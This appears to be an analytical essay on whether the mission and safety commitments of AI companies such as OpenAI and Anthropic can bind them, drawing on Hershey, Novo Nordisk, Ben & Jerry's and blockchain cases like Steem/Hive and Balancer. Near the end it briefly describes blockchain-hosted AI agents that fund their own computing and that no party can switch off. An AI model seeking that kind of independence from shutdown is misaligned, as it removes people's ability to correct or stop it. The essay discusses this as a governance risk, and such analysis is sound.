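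In late 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum decided that the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's no longer qualified to serve and removed them. It could change who held the board's powers over the mission without changing the powers themselves.

Ben & Jerry's co-founder Ben Cohen accuses Magnum of destroying the brand's future by stopping it from criticizing President Donald Trump. Magnum replies that the brand remains a "bold voice for social justice" (The Straits Times, *Ben & Jerry’s co-founder says brand being ‘destroyed’ by Magnum*, 2026).

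The guardians have had limited success in court. On August 21, 2026, a federal judge dismissed major parts of a lawsuit accusing Unilever of trying to silence Ben & Jerry's activism and dismantle its board (Stempel, 2026, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry’s lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). Claims about payments and governance survived (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*). The directors might still win those claims, but by the time of the ruling they had been out of office for months while Magnum ran the business.

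In September, Magnum called Anuradha Mittal, the former independent chair of Ben & Jerry's, "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Magnum was defending itself against the former directors, so its accusation is not neutral evidence. But if it were true, somebody would need the power to dismiss her, and a rule that made guardians impossible to remove would protect bad ones along with good ones.

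The safer design gives that power to someone who does not benefit from an empty seat. For example, the company could take its complaint to a court or an agreed arbitrator, and the guardian could stay in office until the decision. Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's Foundation directors choose their own successors, which avoids Magnum's solution but does not solve the problem of the whole group going wrong together.

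### Foundation control

Some companies have permanently given a foundation most of the shareholder votes. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk but has roughly 77% of the votes. Its special shares cannot be traded on the market, and its articles require it to keep control. Other investors bought the remaining shares knowing they carried less than a quarter of the votes. Novo Nordisk still became Europe's most valuable company for a time.

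Hershey, the American chocolate maker, has a similar structure. A trust that supports a school for children in need owns about 8% of the company and controls about 81% of the votes. In 2016 Hershey's board unanimously rejected a $23 billion bid from the food company Mondelez, without having to fear that shareholders would accept it anyway.

The trust wanted to sell Hershey in 2002 to diversify its investments, although Variant also counts that year, when a $12 billion approach from Wrigley failed, as a case in which the trust blocked a takeover. The lock kept outsiders from forcing a sale, but neither it nor a shareholder vote prevented the trust from pursuing one. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, sued to stop the sale.

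The trust's wish to sell was not obviously a betrayal, because its purpose was to support the school, and a charity with nearly all its money in one company takes a large risk. Townspeople who wanted Hershey to stay independent were defending a purpose that the trust had never clearly promised to serve. An AI foundation could face a similar conflict between raising money for charity and controlling how the company develops AI.

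#### Do foundation-owned companies perform worse?

Variant cites research by the economist Steen Thomsen and the law professor Henry Hansmann, published in 2013 and 2021. The research found that companies owned by foundations earned about the same accounting profits as comparable investor-owned companies, took less risk and survived markedly longer. This is evidence against the common assumption among investors that managers become lazy when their company is safe from takeovers.

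These comparisons do not show that a foundation would make an average company last longer. Founders tend to give a foundation a company that is already profitable and needs little outside money. Founders of struggling companies usually have to sell or bring in new investors. Foundation-owned companies would therefore probably have done fairly well under other owners too.

Survival rates can also mislead if a study counts acquired companies as gone. Suppose that, over several decades, 30 of 100 foundation-owned companies and 30 of 100 investor-owned companies fail, and buyers acquire another 40 of the investor-owned ones. The study would count 70 foundation-owned survivors and only 30 investor-owned ones. Foundation ownership would seem to have more than doubled the survival rate, even though it prevented no failures.

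The evidence is still useful against the claim that foundation control must ruin a business, but less so for judging whether foundations keep a mission, because profit and survival do not measure that. Low risk may also be a poor fit for AI developers, which spend enormous sums before they know what they will earn. The outdoor clothing company Patagonia went furthest, putting all its voting shares in a trust that owns 2% of the equity, but its founder had never taken outside money.

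### Who has the power and the motive

Protecting a board from investors does not ensure that the board will keep the promise. Tallarita argues that the AI companies' structures have this gap. No contract can specify whom to appoint as chief executive or how to weigh safety against revenue in every case, so directors must keep considerable discretion, and outsiders cannot see the directors' characters. He concludes that a commitment is credible only if outsiders have both the power and a strong incentive to enforce it.

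The usual candidates for enforcer have trouble passing this test. State attorneys general have power over charities, but Tallarita wrote in 2024 that they are too busy and understaffed to police them. Two of them have since stopped OpenAI from ending its nonprofit's control, so he was too pessimistic about that case, which was famous and had attracted organized opposition. A less conspicuous company might get less attention. Attorneys general also have motives of their own, such as keeping jobs in the state or winning an election. Those motives helped save Hershey's independence, but they could just as easily lead an attorney general to favor a company that breaks its word. Anthropic was never a charity, so an attorney general would not have the same authority over its mission.

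Shareholders of a public benefit corporation (PBC) can sue to enforce its mission, but they usually have a financial reason not to. Suppose an investor with $2 million in shares wins an order to delay a product, and the share price falls by 5%. The investor has lost $100,000 and paid for a lawsuit, and receives no damages. Only someone who cares about the mission for non-financial reasons would do this. The public has the strongest interest in safe AI but usually has no right to sue.

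Transparency would help those who do have rights. Tallarita wants AI companies to disclose their ownership, executive pay, major contracts and dealings with insiders, much as listed companies do. He points out that Musk had to guess at much of what happened inside OpenAI. Musk also relied on a "founding agreement" that may not have been a contract, and on a promise to share technology for the public benefit "when applicable", which the board would have decided.

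A company could go further and create an enforcer, perhaps by giving an independent safety organization the contractual right to sue over a breach, a budget the company cannot cut, and part of any penalty. The company might buy off a single enforcer, as with Schelling's bet, so several would be safer. Tallarita offers no finished design and thinks the problem may be insoluble.

#### Opportunistic lawsuits

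Rewards for enforcement also attract people who want the reward more than the promise. An outsider who cares only about money will sue if the chance of winning, p, times the reward, R, is greater than the cost of the case, k:

pR > k

With a reward of $10 million and costs of $500,000, any case with more than a 5% chance of success is worth bringing. A company could then face many suits, most of which deserved to fail, and might settle them because defending itself would cost more. A rival could also sue to delay a competitor's product, whether or not the product was dangerous. Musk was running xAI while suing OpenAI, so he would have had a commercial reason to bring the case even if OpenAI had kept its word, though that did not make his arguments wrong.

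Making the loser pay both sides' costs would discourage weak claims. If the company spent $2 million on its defense, the same plaintiff would need at least a 20% chance of winning for a suit to be worthwhile. But a small safety organization might not be able to risk $2.5 million even on a strong case, while a rich competitor could. Delaware's ownership threshold has a similar defect because it screens plaintiffs by how much stock they own, not by the strength of their case.

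Precise promises would help judges dismiss weak claims early. Variant suggests that a company could promise to release its most powerful models only after a named safety evaluation. Anthropic's trouble with biological tests shows how hard it is to write a promise that depends on how dangerous a model is, since the company could not tell whether its own models had crossed the danger threshold. A promise about procedure is easier to check. For example, a judge could easily establish whether an outside reviewer had received the full safety report 30 days before a release. The company could meet that requirement and still release a dangerous model, but only after someone outside the company had seen the evidence.

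## Whether the blockchain lessons carry over to AI companies

Even a precise safety promise protects nobody unless someone takes the company to court over it, whereas Uniswap's exchange contracts hold without anyone's help. Differences like this affect how much blockchain projects can teach about AI companies. The argument that they can teach a good deal rests on three premises:

1. Blockchain founders and AI developers face the same commitment problem. Control is worth little when they promise to limit it and a great deal when they have to keep the promise.
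2. Blockchain pledges held where founders had no escape route, and failed where founders had kept assets or powers.
3. The structures of AI companies leave escape routes open.

If all three are true, nobody should expect these structures to bind an AI company when keeping its promise is expensive.

Andy Hall, a political economist who has studied blockchain governance and worked on oversight at Meta, came close to this argument in *The Enlightened Absolutists* (Free Systems, January 2026). He discussed the "constitution" in which Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave. Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it, and can rewrite it at any time. Hall compared the company to Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose tolerant policies did not bind his successors. He wanted constraints that the people involved would have their own reasons to respect, as North and Weingast thought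 England had after 1688. But he did not compare individual blockchain projects, so his essay does not settle whether their record supports the conclusion.

### How far the premises hold

The timing problem is the same in both fields, but the promises protect different people. A lending service's users have money in its contracts and can withdraw it if the founders break their word. An AI company's safety promise also protects people who have never been its customers and have nothing to withdraw. Its customers may even want the model the promise would hold back. An AI developer may therefore lose less business by breaking its promise than a blockchain founder would.

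A pledge can hold even when there is a way to reverse it. Yearn's token holders could have handed control to a single company and didn't. Across the nine projects, pledges tended to hold best when founders needed the consent of people who stood to lose from a reversal. For an AI company, it therefore matters whether a change is possible, who would have to agree to it, and what they would lose by it.

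OpenAI and Anthropic have both left themselves ways out of their commitments. OpenAI's foundation can give up its special shares, Anthropic's founders may be able to overrule the trust with the employees' help, and each company can revise its own safety policy. But outside investors cannot take over either board just by buying shares. In 2025, two attorneys general made OpenAI keep its nonprofit in control after its directors had been ready to end that control.

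That episode is a counterexample to the conclusion as it stands, because the promise still bound OpenAI when the company wanted to drop it. The same deal removed the profit cap, which the attorneys general did not save. A more defensible conclusion is that a promise will bind an AI company only as far as someone outside management is able and willing to enforce it.

### Code, courts and private boards

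Compound's smart contracts carry out an approved change without any manager's cooperation, while an AI company's directors have to act on their promise themselves. But blockchain founders also made promises that software couldn't carry out. Promises about Aave Labs' website, Optimism's strategy and Uniswap Labs' duty to token holders all depended on people and legal contracts, in much the same way as AI companies' promises do. These arrangements protected users less than Uniswap's unchangeable code did. The outlook for AI companies' promises is therefore worse than for promises carried out by code, and fewer blockchain cases are comparable to them.

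Courts have some advantages over code. A judge can consider what a promise was for, demand documents and respond to events that nobody foresaw. But code can put a system beyond a court's reach. Hu and Rong (2026) point out in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* that imprisoning a developer has no effect on software that is already running, and that Tornado Cash kept operating after its co-founder Alexey Pertsev was sentenced to more than five years in prison. A court order against an AI company is more likely to work while the company runs the model on servers it controls.

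Token votes are also public, while boards meet in private, which makes broken promises harder to detect and can also hide kept ones. Arbitrum's voters learned during the vote on the foundation's budget that it had already spent tokens. OpenAI's safety committee formally delayed two models, but the public learned of this only because the committee's chair testified at a trial.

### Leaving with a copy: Steem and Hive

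Blockchain users who lose a fight over control can sometimes copy the project and leave, as Steem's users did in 2020. Steem was a social media blockchain that rewarded popular posts with tokens, and token holders elected 20 "witnesses" to run it. Its founders had begun creating tokens before the announced launch in 2016 and ended up with about 80% of the early supply.

Many users believed that the founding company, Steemit, would spend this stake on developing the site. In February 2020 they learned that one of the founders had sold the company, including its tokens, to Justin Sun, who ran a rival blockchain called Tron. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Crypto Logic* puts the stake at 20% of all tokens by then, but other estimates are about 30%. Sun's representative told users that the sale contract did not limit what Sun could do with the tokens.

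The witnesses responded by changing the software to freeze Sun's tokens. He then turned to Binance, Huobi and his own exchange, Poloniex, which all held many tokens for their customers. According to The Block's *Tron takeover?*, Tron and Steemit used these tokens to reverse the change and take control of the network. Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, had approved the move but then said the exchange had "no interest in chain governance" (The Block's *Steem community plans hard fork to expel Justin Sun’s Steemit* (2020)).

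Sun's opponents briefly won back half of the witness positions but could not get a lasting majority. On March 20 they launched Hive, a nearly identical blockchain that left out the stake Sun had bought and gave no tokens to many users who had voted for his witnesses. Hive cost about $500,000 to build, and within weeks its tokens were worth roughly three times as much as Steem's.

Many people who left Steem for Hive still had money on Steem, because tokens used for voting took 13 weeks to withdraw. In May, Steem's witnesses moved to confiscate about $5 million worth of tokens from 65 accounts. Fortune's *cryptocurrency is coming for social networks* (2020) called the owners "hostile holders". Sun denied any part in the decision to confiscate the tokens, although his votes had kept those witnesses in office. An unknown person diverted the tokens to another exchange, which did not immediately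 return them, and some of the owners sued.

Steem supports the premise about retained assets. The founders had kept a large block of votes, and users' expectations about those votes did not bind the buyer. The fork then limited the buyer's gain, because many of the people who made the original network valuable moved to the new network.

Copying a project works less well when the valuable part stays behind. In an essay republished by ForkLog, Vitalik Buterin explained that users could easily create a new MakerDAO but would lose the assets locked in the old one. He still wanted projects to be ready to fork, and gave Hive as an example (The Defiant's *vitalik critiques governance*).

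An AI company is harder still to copy. Outsiders don't have an unreleased model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and even with them would still need the staff and data centers to develop the next model. Some companies do publish their weights. Writing in May 2026, Hu and Rong contrast Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download and modify, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which only selected partners could use at the time. Users of a published model can keep the old version if its developer changes course. But this does little to uphold a safety promise, since people who want fewer safeguards can also take a copy and remove them.

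The closest equivalent to a fork at an AI company is for employees to leave. Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in 2024 because he thought safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and moved to Anthropic. One resignation rarely changes a company. A mass resignation could, but when OpenAI's employees threatened one in 2023, they wanted their chief executive back, and they helped to defeat the board that was supposed to protect the mission. The people who could leave Steem, by contrast, wanted to stop a takeover.

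### More capital and faster rivals

Hive's $500,000 is tiny compared with the roughly $70.7 billion in contractual commitments Anthropic has due in a single year. A finished smart contract needs little new capital because its users pay for the computing. AI developers have to keep raising money, and each new investor can ask for a weaker promise. If a company had a 10% chance of giving in at each funding round, its promise would have a 43% chance of lasting through eight rounds.

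Groups other than investors also have a financial stake in AI companies. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from ordinary shareholders but gave a share of future profits to other groups, which it calls "superstakeholders". These include employees with scarce skills and the technology companies that supply computing power. The title refers to a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales that market pressure makes companies gradually drop their social commitments.

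Blockchain projects made a similar mistake when they moved decisions from a company to token holders, who also profit from a higher token price. The parallel isn't exact, since some employees choose an AI company for its mission and would give up money to protect it. But it suggests that keeping investors off the board is not enough if the board depends on other people who want the same things as investors. The chapter finds a similar gap in the enforcement of Anthropic's trust. Shareholders might sue trustees who cost them money but would have little reason to sue trustees who allowed a profitable risk.

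Competition makes promises harder to keep and can make them less useful. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, a company that waits loses sales and may prevent little harm. Optimism's founders cited competition when they took back control, as did Anthropic when it dropped its commitment to pause.

Hall replies that a company with credible outside oversight might attract better researchers and push its rivals to follow. If not, the company could make its promise conditional. For example, it could agree that once OpenAI and Google DeepMind accept reviewers with the power to halt a release, it will too. This would reduce the fear of falling behind. But every company could wait for the others to move, and somebody would have to check that each company's reviewers really had that power.

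### Variant's plan to add locks later

Variant, a crypto fund co-founded by Walden, proposed in June 2026 that AI founders deal with the need for capital by binding themselves in stages. The fund admits that the staged approach in Walden's playbook has had mixed results in blockchain projects, where voting power has often stayed with a few holders. It therefore advises AI founders to put the later stages in writing and make them hard to reverse.

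Under the plan, founders would start with the lock that investors object to least, a charter clause requiring a large majority to change the mission. Stronger locks would take effect at later milestones, such as a funding round at an agreed share price, a certain level of AI capability, or a stock market listing. They could include a mission body with a veto, control by a foundation, or a permanent trust. Variant wants the veto to cover specific actions, such as selling the company or releasing a model above a defined risk level, so that a court could tell whether the company had ignored it.

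This improves on Walden's playbook, which had no deadlines. But a promise to add a lock later is itself a pledge, and the company can cancel it before the milestone. A safer version would give the mission body its special shares on the first day and let their powers grow automatically. That body could then block a cancellation, as long as the charter also covered mergers and conversions. Anthropic used a similar method to give its trust a majority of the board.

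The company would also have some control over when it reached each milestone. It could borrow money instead of selling shares, stay private, or decide that its tests had not shown the relevant capability. A final date, like the four-year limit in Anthropic's schedule, would prevent endless delay, but it would not help if a dangerous model arrived before then.

Variant acknowledges that it provides the kind of funding these locks would make harder to get. A staged plan lets early investors buy shares while the company is still fairly unrestricted, and perhaps sell them before the strictest rules apply. This gives a venture fund a reason to prefer a later lock, though the benefit may be modest because later buyers should pay less for shares if they know a lock is coming.

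Variant cites research on staged control by Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, who argued in 2017 that a founder's special voting rights should expire because they become less valuable and more costly to the company over time. This argument supports eventually taking power away from founders, but not giving that power to a foundation forever, since the foundation's judgment may also get worse.

### What cryptography can and cannot bind

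*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists reputation, delegation to a trusted party, contracts and hardware as ways to make commitments. Cryptography can strengthen some of these by making a promise hard to alter or by letting software enforce it.

The simplest method is to publish a digital fingerprint, or hash, of a file. Any change to the file would produce a different fingerprint. If a developer published one for its risk report before each release, investigators could later confirm that the developer had not rewritten the report after an accident. The fingerprint would not show that the report was accurate.

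A smart contract could add a penalty. For example, a developer could deposit $1 billion in a contract that sends the money to a charity if the developer releases a model before three of five named reviewers approve it. The contract can count signatures and check dates, but someone has to report that the model is in use, and the contract will act on that report even if it is false. It also cannot detect whether the company pressured the reviewers, gave them a different model to test, or secretly uses another model for its own work.

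Some of these gaps are easier to close than others. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes cryptographic proofs that a particular computation ran correctly. A company could use such a proof to show that an answer came from the model reviewers had approved, without revealing the model's weights. In 2023, producing these proofs made even GPT-2, a very small model by today's standards, take 10 to 20 times as long to run. Faster proofs would make the method more practical, but they would still not reveal anything about a model the company had never registered.

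Sun and colleagues, who worked for blockchain organizations and investors, wrote about deals between AI agents. Their main concern, "whether the inputs to the commitment reflect the true state of the world", applies equally to AI companies. They also warn that an intermediary could take bribes to misreport an agent's settings if nobody else could prove that it had lied. A safety reviewer with sole access to a secret model would face the same temptation.

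A $1 billion deposit would not stop a company that expected to earn $5 billion by releasing a model early. Cryptography is more useful for protecting records and payments than for deciding whether a model is safe.

### When binding is a mistake

A binding commitment can do harm even when it works as intended. Balancer, an exchange that runs on smart contracts, designed some of its pools so that its team could pause them only for a limited time after launch. On November 3, 2025, attackers used a rounding error to take more than $100 million across nine networks, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025). Rekt's *Balancer* reports that emergency controls froze the newer pools about 20 minutes after the first alert. The team could no longer pause the older pools, so the attackers kept emptying them.

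*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) calls this "premature ossification". Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents and studied 52 interventions in detail. Keyholders typically contained an attack in about 30 minutes, while committees took 60 to 90 minutes and votes took days or weeks. Committees prevented a larger share of losses than keyholders did, but there were only nine committee cases and the attacks differed, so this doesn't establish that committees are better.

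Elem and Talmon compare possible arrangements with a formula:

Expected cost = C + Σ Pr(h) × [T × D(h) + B]

C is the standing cost of letting someone intervene, including lost trust. Pr(h) is the probability of incident h, D(h) is the damage it does per hour, T is the time needed to stop it, and B is the disruption caused by stopping it. All the figures in the table are invented, including the 10% chance of one incident and the $1 million disruption cost.

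| Who can intervene | Standing cost | Time needed | Expected cost at $2 million damage an hour | Expected cost at $100,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | $5 million | 30 minutes | $5.2 million | $5.1 million |
| A committee | $1 million | 75 minutes | $1.35 million | $1.11 million |
| All voters | $0 | 72 hours | $14.5 million | $0.82 million |

Under the formula, the best option is the committee when damage spreads quickly and the vote when it spreads slowly. Elem and Talmon caution that nobody can measure the standing cost or the disruption with much confidence, so the formula mainly helps organize the decision.

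AI developers also know too little to fix every rule in advance. If Anthropic's charter had permanently required its biological tests, the company would have had to keep using them after they became inconclusive.

This argument better supports keeping the power to stop a model than keeping the power to release one. A company can promise not to release a model without an outside guardian's approval and still let its executives shut the model down at once. The promise conflicts with safety only when safety requires a release. For example, if a model can find software flaws, defenders might need it before attackers get a similar one. A slow or overcautious guardian could make people less safe in that case.

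The guardian may also misuse its power or keep it after it is no longer needed. Hershey's trust could pursue a sale that no shareholder vote could stop, and Elster's objection that rule-makers often bind other people applies to founders who appoint a guardian. Elem and Talmon warn that temporary powers can become routine, citing Israel, which has repeatedly renewed its state of emergency since 1948. They recommend that emergency committees regularly seek a new mandate, and that the power to pause software expire only after the software has met specific security milestones. Under that second rule, Balancer's older pools would not have lost their protection on a fixed date.

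Founders should be especially careful about making an AI system itself impossible to control. Hu and Rong describe blockchain-based agents that hold their own money, pay for their own computing and run on machines that no single party can switch off. If someone later developed a better safety rule, nobody could apply it to such an agent. Founders who give a trust power over their company still leave someone able to stop its models, which may not be true if they give up control of a running model.

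Hall's own proposal for Anthropic is more limited. An outside board of five to seven people could delay any deployment by 90 days while independent reviewers examined it, after a board vote or a petition from employees. A mistaken delay might still cost the company a lot of money, but the board could not block a useful model forever.
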